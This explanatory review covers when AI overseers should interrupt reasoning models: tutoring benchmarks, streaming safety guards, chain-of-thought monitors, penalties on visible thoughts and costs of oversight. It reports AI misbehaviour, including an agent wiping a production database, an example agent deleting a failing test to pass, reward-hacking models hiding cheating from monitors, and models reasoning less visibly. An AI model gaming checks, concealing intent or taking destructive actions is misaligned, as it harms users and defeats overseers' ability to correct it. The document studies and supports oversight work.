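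GPT-5.2 seems to have responded to the problem and its solution more than to the student's reasoning. When the researchers showed it code-debugging reasoning 300 characters at a time, it intervened after 302 characters on average, and when they showed it whole sentences, it intervened after about one sentence. The 18% average therefore depends partly on the size of the first piece. GPT-5.2 also interrupted every time the student was another copy of GPT-5.2.

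Telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference on code debugging, and neither did asking it to help the student reason independently. It still intervened on every problem, after about 50 characters. But the researchers tried these instructions only with this model and task. The instructions might work on a teacher model that intervenes less often by default.

### What people did instead

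Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people online to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half read the chain piece by piece, and half saw the whole chain first. Like the models, they had the solutions, so access to the answer can't explain any difference between the people and the models.

| | People, piece by piece | Models, piece by piece | People, whole chain | Models, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
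| Episodes with an intervention | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% | 24% | 63% | 57% |
| Interventions when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 29.7% | 45.1% | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Messages that only rejected a wrong path or confirmed a right one | 12.6% | 0% | 22.7% | 0% |

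One brain teaser turns the word BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter at a time, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted after 50 characters, when the student had only begun to describe the puzzle, and explained how to hear the phrase in the two words. A human participant waited until the student had finished an explanation that missed the pun, then suggested saying the phrase aloud.

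Early interruptions also leave little to correct. When reading piece by piece, people corrected a local error in 16.2% of their messages, and models did so in 2.9%. When models could see the whole chain, their share rose to 10.5%.

Another result suggests that the models' messages often gave away the answer. When the student had to answer immediately after the message, with no further reasoning, the net gain per intervention rose from 17 to 24 percentage points in code debugging and fell only from 30 to 27 on brain teasers. In mathematics the gain was smaller without further reasoning, so there the student still needed to reason after the message.

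People are an imperfect standard for an overseer. More than half of the participants had never taught, and they interrupted good chains about as often when they knew the ending as when they did not. Some of those messages were praise, which a pupil may welcome but which does not help a model that is already right. The design also encouraged people to wait, because they could advance the text with a key press but had to type a message to intervene. They could also comment after the last piece, which probably made their average intervention later. The student solved only six of the 30 teasers alone, so the figures for good chains are based on few problems.

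### Did the student learn anything?

To test for learning, the researchers gave the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills as earlier ones. The student worked on each new problem three times: once with no other text, once with its own unaided attempt at the related earlier problem, and once with the version of that attempt in which the teacher had intervened.

The unaided attempt changed accuracy by −1 percentage point in mathematics, −3 in code debugging and +3 on brain teasers. With the teacher's help included, the changes were −2, −4 and +4. Neither version significantly improved accuracy.

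This result is little evidence about whether such help would be useful in training, because the student's weights never changed. It could learn only from text placed before the next question. The student also gained nothing from its own earlier attempts, so it may have been poor at using examples of this kind. A stronger student, or training on many corrected chains, could give a different result.

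### Real tutoring sessions

TutorMoments, introduced by Zhang, Ross and colleagues in *When Help is Unhelpful*, tests a similar judgement in tutoring. They started from 462 transcripts of online sessions, almost all in mathematics, with pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked moments where the human tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. At some of these moments the pupil needed support, and at others the pupil was ready for a harder question or could explain the reasoning alone.

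For 520 of these moments, split evenly between the two kinds, a language model took over as tutor. The model wrote three replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the pupil between them. Another model then scored the tutor on whether it had given support or a challenge when the teachers thought that was appropriate, and whether it had helped too much.

Each tutor was tested with two prompts. The plain prompt instructed it to use its knowledge of great tutoring. The detailed prompt explained the choice between supporting and challenging a pupil and warned against excessive help. The table shows four of the seven models, with the plain prompt's score first.

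| Tutor | Gave support where it fitted | Gave a challenge where it fitted | Avoided excessive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

The teachers often chose the moments behind the human scores because the tutoring could have gone better, so those scores don't show that the models tutor better than people.

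The detailed prompt raised every score, but it also described what the scoring would reward. A tutor could do well by asking for explanations everywhere, without recognising which pupils were ready. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the mix of actions a tutor used in the two kinds of moment:

D(S‖R) = Σ S(a) log(S(a) / R(a)).

S(a) is the share of action a when support was appropriate, and R(a) is its share when a challenge was appropriate. The result is zero if the tutor acts the same way in both cases. With the detailed prompt, it rose from 0.143 to 0.310 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model adapted more. For Claude Opus 4.8 it rose only from 0.173 to 0.181, although the model's score for giving challenges quadrupled. Much of the improvement in that score probably came from a change in the model's general style.

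The scores are also noisy. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for a challenge, they all agreed only 63% of the time, and the scoring model was less reliable at spotting challenges than at spotting support. No real pupil took part in the replays, so they don't measure learning.

Prompting worked far better in TutorMoments than in Int-Bench, perhaps because the tutor could judge the pupil from a long conversation instead of 50 characters. A TutorMoments tutor also has to reply every time, so it decides how much to help, while an Int-Bench teacher can stay silent. It may be easier to prompt a model to give gentler help than to give none.

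The problem also occurs with real students. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university course and found that over 95% explained the material or solved the problem. The trial by Bastani and colleagues found that complete answers from a chatbot left students worse off once they lost access to it.

### Uncertainty or habit?

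A teacher that reads piece by piece can't check whether the student will recover, so intervening might be a sensible precaution. The second condition of Int-Bench supports this explanation, because teachers intervened less than 3% of the time once they had information that the student would succeed.

But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the models intervened so early. A teacher that was only uncertain should have kept reading, because waiting for another 50 characters carried no penalty and would have revealed more about how the student was doing. Gemini 3 Flash faced the same uncertainty in mathematics and usually waited, as did people on the brain teasers. The instruction to help students solve problems "effectively and efficiently" may have had some influence, but every model received it.

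The rest looks like a habit from training. In *TutorMoments* (2026), its announcement of the tutoring test, Ai2 points out that developers train models to be helpful, and that a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part for the user.

Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, suggest a more specific cause in models built for tutoring. The people or models who write example replies for training can usually see the right answer, so an intervention always looks justified to them. A tutor trained on those examples learns to be just as decisive without having the same information. To check how useful the interventions were, they compared each action a in a situation x with letting the student continue:

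value(x, a) = progress after a − progress without intervention.

A simulated student continued several times after a hint and several times after silence, and a judge model scored each continuation as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for none. If the average score is 0.8 both with the hint and without it, the hint has no value. Nearly half of the interventions in the training data had a value of zero or less. A tutor trained on these values almost never intervened needlessly in simulated sessions, and students reached the right answer in about three to four fewer turns than with existing tutors that teach by asking questions.

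That is good evidence that training can remove the habit, but weaker evidence about where it came from. The people in Int-Bench could see the answers and still waited, so seeing the answer doesn't by itself make a teacher impatient.

A second experiment suggests that a model can keep overhelping even when this earns no extra reward. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a tutor whose training reward depended on how well a simulated student did on a related problem, so giving away the answer to the current one earned nothing extra. The tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, unless the reward also had strict conditions that ruled this out. The simulated students learned equally well either way. Removing an incentive to overhelp may therefore not be enough, and developers may have to penalise it directly.

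The question an overseer is asked could matter too. For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors made by computer-using agents. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. A language model that had to predict whether each error would last identified only 44% to 57% of the lasting ones, depending on the agent. It was too optimistic about recovery, the opposite of the fault in Int-Bench. The models and tasks were different, but it would be worth testing whether an overseer is more patient when asked "Will this fix itself?" than when asked "Do you want to intervene?"

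Developers can also train an overseer on how past runs ended. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared such examples for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the interventions GPT-5.5 proposed. The small overseers the researchers trained raised the agents' task completion rate by up to 14%. Without any training, an overseer could send a reminder first and take over only if the problem persists, as Qian and colleagues' SOMA does.

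### Planning when not to help

Even accurate help can do damage if people stop listening to it. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) built a mathematical model of an assistant that takes this into account. A person makes a series of decisions. Without help, they are always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the person follows it with probability θ, which represents how engaged they are.

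Unneeded advice lowers the person's engagement, θ, to 0.7θ. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it to θ + 0.3(1 − θ), and so does a mistake the person makes alone. Suppose θ starts at 1 and the assistant gives three pieces of unneeded advice. Engagement falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If the next situation is unfamiliar, the person follows the advice 34% of the time and otherwise has a 30% chance of being right, so their overall chance of being right is about 54%. If the assistant had stayed silent until then, it would have been 100%.

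The assistant can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from the person's decisions and plans several steps ahead. In a simulation of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with this planning, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. The advantage disappears when the person is less reliable in familiar situations. If their accuracy there is 80%, the best plan is to give advice every time.

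These results follow from assumptions that Steyvers and Mayer had not tested on people. They also model the harm of interrupting as lost attention rather than lost learning. A reasoning model doesn't get bored, although a chain full of false alarms might lead it to dismiss a correct one. The human staff who receive an overseer's alerts are a closer match, because they may pay less attention to a serious alert if most alerts concern chains that would have ended well.

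## What changes when the danger is harm rather than a wrong answer?

An overseer has more reason to step in early when a chain of reasoning could lead to harm, because some harmful acts can't be undone. Harmful reasoning is also harder to catch, because it can be correct at every step and so pass checks for errors. And if developers train a model on the overseer's verdicts, the model may learn to leave out the parts of its reasoning that would reveal the harm.

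### Acts that can't be undone

In the pencil problem, waiting for the model to fix its division uses a few lines of text. Waiting can be far more harmful with an agent. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been a routine migration. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) note in *StepShield* that the assistant's actions looked harmless until the damage was done.

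Suppose an agent that has decided to delete a database will reverse the decision 95% of the time if left alone. That would be a strong argument for waiting if the danger were only a wrong answer, but here it means losing 50 databases in every 1,000 such cases. The agent also doesn't learn from these losses at run time. Developers who want a model to practise reversing bad decisions can train it on simulated systems, where a deletion does no harm.

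The model's reasoning rarely does damage by itself. If the overseer can hold back commands until it has read the reasoning behind them, it can let the model finish thinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task, so developers could reserve this delay for commands such as deletions and payments. Delaying commands doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon that appear on a user's screen as the model writes them.

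### Reasoning with no errors in it

Suppose an agent has to get a program to pass its tests, and writes:

1. The test for leap years fails.
2. I can edit the test file.
3. If I delete that test, all the others will pass.

Every line is true and the plan works, so there is no reason for a process reward model that judges correctness to mark any line down. A progress score would rise at step 3 because passing the tests has become more likely. Xiong and colleagues' check for a falling chance of success would not flag the chain either.

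Self-correction is also less likely to help, because the model would find nothing false when rechecking these three lines. It would have to object to the plan itself.

The overseer has to assess what the reasoning is for and whom it could hurt, because the subject and vocabulary are poor guides to harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the examples of a security engineer who asks how an attack works in order to block it, and a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. Harmful and harmless answers to such questions use much the same words, and differ mainly in how much usable detail they give and for what purpose.

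### Considering a harmful act and deciding on it

An agent that is short of disk space might write, "I could delete the customer database, but nobody has backed it up, so I'll ask first." Another might write, "I'll delete the customer database now." Both agents mention deleting the database, but only the second has decided to do it. An overseer that interrupts at the word "delete" would stop both.

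There is a good case for letting the model continue in the first example. A model often has to name a danger in order to avoid it, and a refusal usually starts with recognising what is wrong with the request. An overseer that stops the chain at the first bad idea also loses useful evidence, including what the model would have decided. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al.) argues that visible reasoning can give an early view of a model's goals, even if the model never acts on them.

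A model can go from deciding to acting without writing anything in between. It can also recognise a danger and still not avoid it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) shows a chain in which a model calls a request illegal and notes that it should not respond, then gives the harmful instructions anyway. In most Hazardworld chains that ended in an unsafe move, the model had named a safe one earlier.

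A reasonable compromise is for the overseer to watch more closely once a harmful option appears, and to interrupt when the model chooses it or starts preparing for it. This requires the overseer to tell from an unfinished chain whether the model will act on the harmful option.

### Predicting a harmful answer from an unfinished chain

Chan and colleagues tested this on small open-weight reasoning models that had lost some of their safety training when developers taught them to reason. They gave the models harmful requests and tried to predict from each chain whether the model would refuse or comply. Some monitors read the text, while another, a simple classifier called a linear probe, used the model's internal activity.

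The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for one model with chains of up to 500 tokens.

| Set of requests | Guessing | GPT-4.1-nano reading the chain | Classifier for harmful text | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| HarmBench | 33.1 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 73.7 |

These scores measure how well each method identified the safe answers, which were the minority, so a score of 70 doesn't mean the probe caught 70% of the harmful ones. The classifier for harmful text did poorly because harmful-sounding chains often ended in refusals, and harmless-sounding chains often led to harmful answers. Seven graduate students judged a sample of 60 chains less accurately than the probe did, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't.

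Chan and colleagues then gave the probe only part of each chain. Its score rose in roughly a straight line, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 with the whole chain. They conclude that reliable prediction takes about half the chain. A straight line would put the halfway score at only about 63 to 65, which might be enough for the overseer to look more closely, but hardly enough for it to take over. Much of the signal also seems to come from the request, since the probe already did far better than guessing before the model began to reason.

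The study covers only refusals of harmful requests. If an agent comes up with a harmful plan during an ordinary task, there is no suspicious request to alert the overseer.

### Guards that judge text as it appears

Developers have built many classifiers, called streaming guards, that score a model's answer while the model is still writing it. These guards mostly read answers rather than chains of thought, but their developers face the same choice about when to interrupt the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

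HaloGuard 2.0, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, estimates after each token t the probability p(t) that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer at the first token where:

p(t) ≥ 0.975, or both p(t − 1) and p(t) ≥ 0.70.

Readings of 0.80, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.72 would therefore trigger a stop at the fourth token, and a single reading of 0.98 would trigger one immediately. SOMA, by contrast, gathers evidence over hundreds of tokens before it takes over. Lenin and colleagues rejected rules that need a long run of high readings because such rules can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Their guard adds 0.37 milliseconds per token when one high-end chip handles 64 answers at a time.

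Other guards adjust the delay directly. The one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops after k harmful tokens, so raising k reduces false alarms but misses more harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) cites an F1 score of at least 0.95 for a guard of this type after about 18% of the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, and its early stops saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the test.

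These results look much better than the probe's, but the tests may overstate how well the guards work. In HaloGuard's original training data, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. A guard can score well on such data by judging the request alone. Lenin and colleagues checked for this with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A guard trained on the original data handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It was then trained further on 106,043 examples, in which about half of the unsafe answers turned harmful partway through. Its average F1 score over six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms.

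Some guards also stop before anything harmful has appeared. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first harmful token in 300 answers, and two earlier guards, including one from Qwen3Guard, tended to stop well before it. The paper attributes this to a reliance on keywords. Qwen3Guard's early stops may also reflect how its developers defined unsafe text. They sampled continuations from each prefix and labelled the point from which most turned out unsafe, so an early stop can be a correct prediction under that definition. Because the 300 answers all turned harmful, the comparison doesn't measure how often these guards stop answers that stay safe. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that streaming guards often block harmless text on sensitive subjects because they judge it without the text that follows.

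### Was the warning in time?

For agents, Felicia and colleagues measure timing separately from detection. They built 9,429 records of coding agents at work and marked the step at which any violation began, such as stealing data or destroying files. Their early intervention rate is:

violations flagged within three steps of their start ÷ all violations flagged.

An alert before the violation starts does not count as timely. A guard with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the runs that contained a violation, but its early intervention rate was only 0.23, about the same as random timing (0.24), because more than three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless earlier code. It therefore gave a timely warning for only about 20% of violations (0.86 × 0.23). A detector that judged meaning instead of patterns had an early intervention rate about four times as high. No method combined high detection,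 few false alarms and good timing.

Even this measure counts some alerts as early when they come too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as an alert two steps after an agent deletes a database. To prevent such harm, the overseer has to check the command before it runs. The records are also tidier than the logs of working agents, because language models wrote them, based on real incidents.

### Penalising bad thoughts

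When an overseer finds a harmful thought, developers could penalise it in training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that such penalties reduced visible bad thoughts more than bad behaviour.

The penalty applies only if the thought appears in the text, so training favours any change that keeps the thought out of the text, whether or not the behaviour changes. In an invented example, a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the overseer spots 90 of those cases from the reasoning. After training with penalties, the model cheats in 80 of 1,000 attempts, and the overseer spots 8. The overseer's count has fallen by 91%, but cheating has fallen by only 20%, and unnoticed cases have risen from 10 to 72.

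This result led to the advice to monitor reasoning without training against it. Korbak and colleagues explain that such reasoning is informative because standard training for reasoning models rewards the final result and puts no direct pressure on the chain. The chain can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave.

Interrupting a model at run time is compatible with this advice because it doesn't change the model's weights. Problems start when the overseer's verdict influences later training, which can happen in several ways.

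| What developers do with the verdict | Pressure on the visible reasoning |
|---|---|
| Stop the chain or block the action at run time | None, unless the run later becomes training data |
| Repair a test that the model was caught cheating on | Indirect, because cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning survives the repairs |
| Let graders of the answer see the reasoning | Indirect, because they may mark an answer down for the thoughts behind it |
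| Lower the reward for a chain with bad thoughts | Direct |

Interruptions during training belong near the bottom of this table. If a chain receives no reward when the overseer stops it, the interruption works as a penalty, even if nobody intended one. Letting a copy of the chain continue unseen to prevent dependence would remove that pressure. But a copy that cheats successfully would then receive a reward, so developers would have to judge its actions without using its reasoning.

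Avoiding every form of pressure is difficult. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly chosen rewards as another cause, and notes that training the answer can also change the reasoning because the same model writes both. Length penalties can also remove reasoning steps that an overseer needs.

### Should developers ever train the reasoning?

Korbak and colleagues don't treat the advice as absolute. They think some forms of process supervision might make models much safer, for example by steering them towards safer reasoning or by letting people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If safety improved dramatically and monitorability fell only slightly, developers might reasonably accept the trade-off. They call this plausible but far from clear.

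A different reply is to train the chain to be more informative, without telling the model what an overseer is looking for. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have the model write several chains and answers for the same question x. For each chain z and its answer o, the reward is:

r = (1/length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z′) over all the chains z′)].

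The reward is high if the answer is much more likely after its own chain than after the others. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average across the four chains is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the chain contains nothing relevant and the answer has a probability of 0.3 after every chain, the reward is zero. The method also penalises the model for changing which answers follow a given chain, so it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

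The researchers tried this on a small model whose reasoning no longer revealed its cheating on programming tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating solutions that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Solutions that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% |

Unnoticed cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to 17%, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. The method also helped with a larger model that had become harder to monitor after being trained to write shorter chains. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings.

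A more informative chain isn't necessarily more informative about harm. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the information that a chain Z gives about an output O, for a prompt X, into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Here Y is the property the overseer cares about, such as whether the output is harmful. Training raises the total, but the increase could come entirely from the last term, which covers everything else about the output. In the paper's experiments, monitors generally did become more accurate as the total rose.

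### How long will visible reasoning be useful?

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that a model has to write down and reasoning that it merely tends to write down. In the standard design for language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Monitoring that text offers some protection against harms that need careful planning, but much less against simple ones, since deleting a database may take no reasoning.

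Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. That is a large jump, though skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a harmful act.

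*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design add to this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong writer draganover (2026), mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If so, the model can take more steps before it has to write anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think Astra reasons less in visible text.

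Models are also gaining more control over what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented their lack of control as reassuring. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being told.

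Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews and other evidence in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

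### Asking the model about itself

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer could question the model directly. But models aren't normally trained to report their own misbehaviour, so their answers are unreliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the research group Transluce, describes a way to train a separate "observer" role inside the same model. The observer answers questions about the assistant, the role that talks to users, and is rewarded only for accuracy.

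In one exercise, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to explain the behaviour. In another, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond.

They compared the observer with other methods on five tests of behaviour such as cheating on programming tasks and lying under pressure. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

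| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder of the model's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Larger models that learned from the same data but did not share the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so access to the assistant's computation seems to help. Observer training also made the assistant easier to oversee by other means. After the training, simply asking it about its behaviour scored 0.892.

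The assistant doesn't see the observer's questions and answers, so an overseer could consult the observer partway through a task without disturbing the assistant's reasoning, and interrupt only if the answer was worrying. The tests don't show how well this would work, because they used complete transcripts from one model with its reasoning switched off. They also didn't compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score dropped to 0.823, about the same as an outside model's.

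The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, just as penalizing a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. Since the assistant and observer share weights, training that makes the assistant misbehave might also make the observer less reliable. They have not yet tested the observer on models trained to have hidden goals.

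## What does oversight cost, and when is an interruption worth it?

An interruption is worth making when it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. With rough values from Int-Bench, and ignoring other downsides, an overseer should interrupt once a chain has about a 22% chance of ending badly. If a bad ending is ten times as harmful, a 5% chance is enough, even after allowing for some other downsides. Monitoring also has downsides of its own, even if the overseer never interrupts.

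### The price of reading along

At every check, the overseer uses computation to read the chain and write a verdict, and the reasoning model may have to wait. When the overseer interrupts, the model also uses tokens to deal with the message, and some chains that would have ended well end badly. In training, interruptions also give the model less practice at correcting itself and less incentive to do so.

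Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the computing cost when the overseer is a language model. In words, it is:

cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × tokens written per verdict × number of verdicts.

The number of tokens an overseer reads depends heavily on how far back it looks. Suppose it checks a 10,000-token chain every 250 tokens, or 40 times. If it rereads everything each time, it reads 250 tokens, then 500, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 205,000. If it reads only the last 2,000 tokens, the first eight checks take 9,000 tokens and the other 32 take 64,000, for a total of 73,000.

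| What the overseer reads at each check | Total for a 10,000-token chain | Total for a 20,000-token chain |
|---|---|---|
| The new 250 tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The last 2,000 tokens | 73,000 | 153,000 |
| The whole chain so far | 205,000 | 810,000 |

If the overseer rereads the whole chain at each check, doubling the chain's length roughly quadruples the compute required. If it reads only the last 2,000 tokens, the compute only about doubles, but the overseer can't notice when the model contradicts something it wrote 5,000 tokens earlier.

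Rereading can take less computation than these totals suggest, because a model can reuse stored work on text it has already read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that saves computation this way when it reads the same material twice. An overseer that rereads the whole chain could also benefit, since each prefix starts with the previous one. A moving 2,000-token window starts at a different point each time, so its stored work is harder to reuse.

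The overseer's written output can also use many tokens. A one-token verdict at each of 40 checks comes to 40 tokens, but 200 tokens of reasoning per check comes to 8,000, almost as long as the chain. Pramod and colleagues averaged five verdicts per check for many of their monitors, which would take 40,000 tokens here if each verdict included 200 tokens of reasoning. If the model pauses for half a second at each check, the user waits an extra 20 seconds.

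### A cheap check before an expensive one

An overseer can save computation by reasoning carefully only about cases that a quick check has flagged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its auto mode, where a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action. Actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. For riskier actions, the classifier first gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

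| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose a quick check takes 1 unit of compute and careful reasoning takes 20. If every action gets the quick check and 8.5% of harmless actions go on to careful reasoning, the average for harmless actions is 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 units, compared with 20 if the overseer reasoned carefully about every action.

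The savings come with more misses. The classifier blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so the second check can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first one missed. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

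False alarms do little harm here because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. This system therefore oversees actions, not chains of thought, but developers could use two stages to oversee either.

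How small a monitor can be depends on the attack it has to catch. Pramod and colleagues measured monitors' AUROC on two kinds of attack. When a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, monitors that read the whole conversation scored at least 0.90, even when they ran on a model with 2 billion parameters. When an attacker hid instructions in something the agent read, such as an email, a monitor that judged the agent's actions scored 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model but 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

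### The limits of human attention

People who have to approve every action tend to stop reading carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. It also describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks while the agent asked for permissions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

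The testers weren't protecting their own work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The change over a session is more informative. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which gives some support to Steyvers and Mayer's untested assumption that people become less attentive after unneeded advice.

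Experienced users seem to supervise differently. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns for people with about 10 sessions to around 9% for experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

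Anthropic suggests that new users review each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from other users to begin with. The data also don't show whether the interruptions improved the work. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users had received enough help to continue alone.

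An overseer can also watch less closely if it can rely on the agent to ask for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, though its questions may not have come at the best moments.

Schools face a similar shortage of attention when a few tutors look after many students. In *Brief but Impactful*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed 191 middle-school students who practised mathematics with tutoring software while human tutors visited them by video. The median visit lasted 14 minutes. Students completed 61% more steps per minute during a visit, after adjusting for time in the session.

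This pace was only slightly higher in longer visits, at 41% above the usual level in a 10-minute visit and 48% above it in a 20-minute one. Borchers and colleagues conclude that tutors with little time may do better to make several short visits. But these figures are per-minute averages over the whole visit, so the benefit did not run out after ten minutes. One 20-minute visit yields as much extra work as 9.6 ordinary minutes (0.48 × 20), compared with 8.2 for two 10-minute visits.

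The case for short visits depends more on what happens afterwards. Students' pace rose after a typical visit, but it rose more slowly after a longer one. Short visits also let a tutor reach more students. The study can't show that the visits caused the faster work, because tutors chose whom to visit and were told to prioritise idle students. It also measured completed steps, and the tutor may have largely supplied some of them.

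### Letting the learner call for help

A person can avoid constant watching if the system being supervised decides when to ask for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed such a method for robots that learn from human demonstrations. They measure the burden on the person as:

burden = number of handovers × (time lost in switching + time the person spends in control).

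The robot hands over control when the situation is unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The method detects unfamiliar situations by training several versions of the robot's policy on different samples and measuring how much they disagree. It needs both tests because a familiar situation can still be risky, and the success estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

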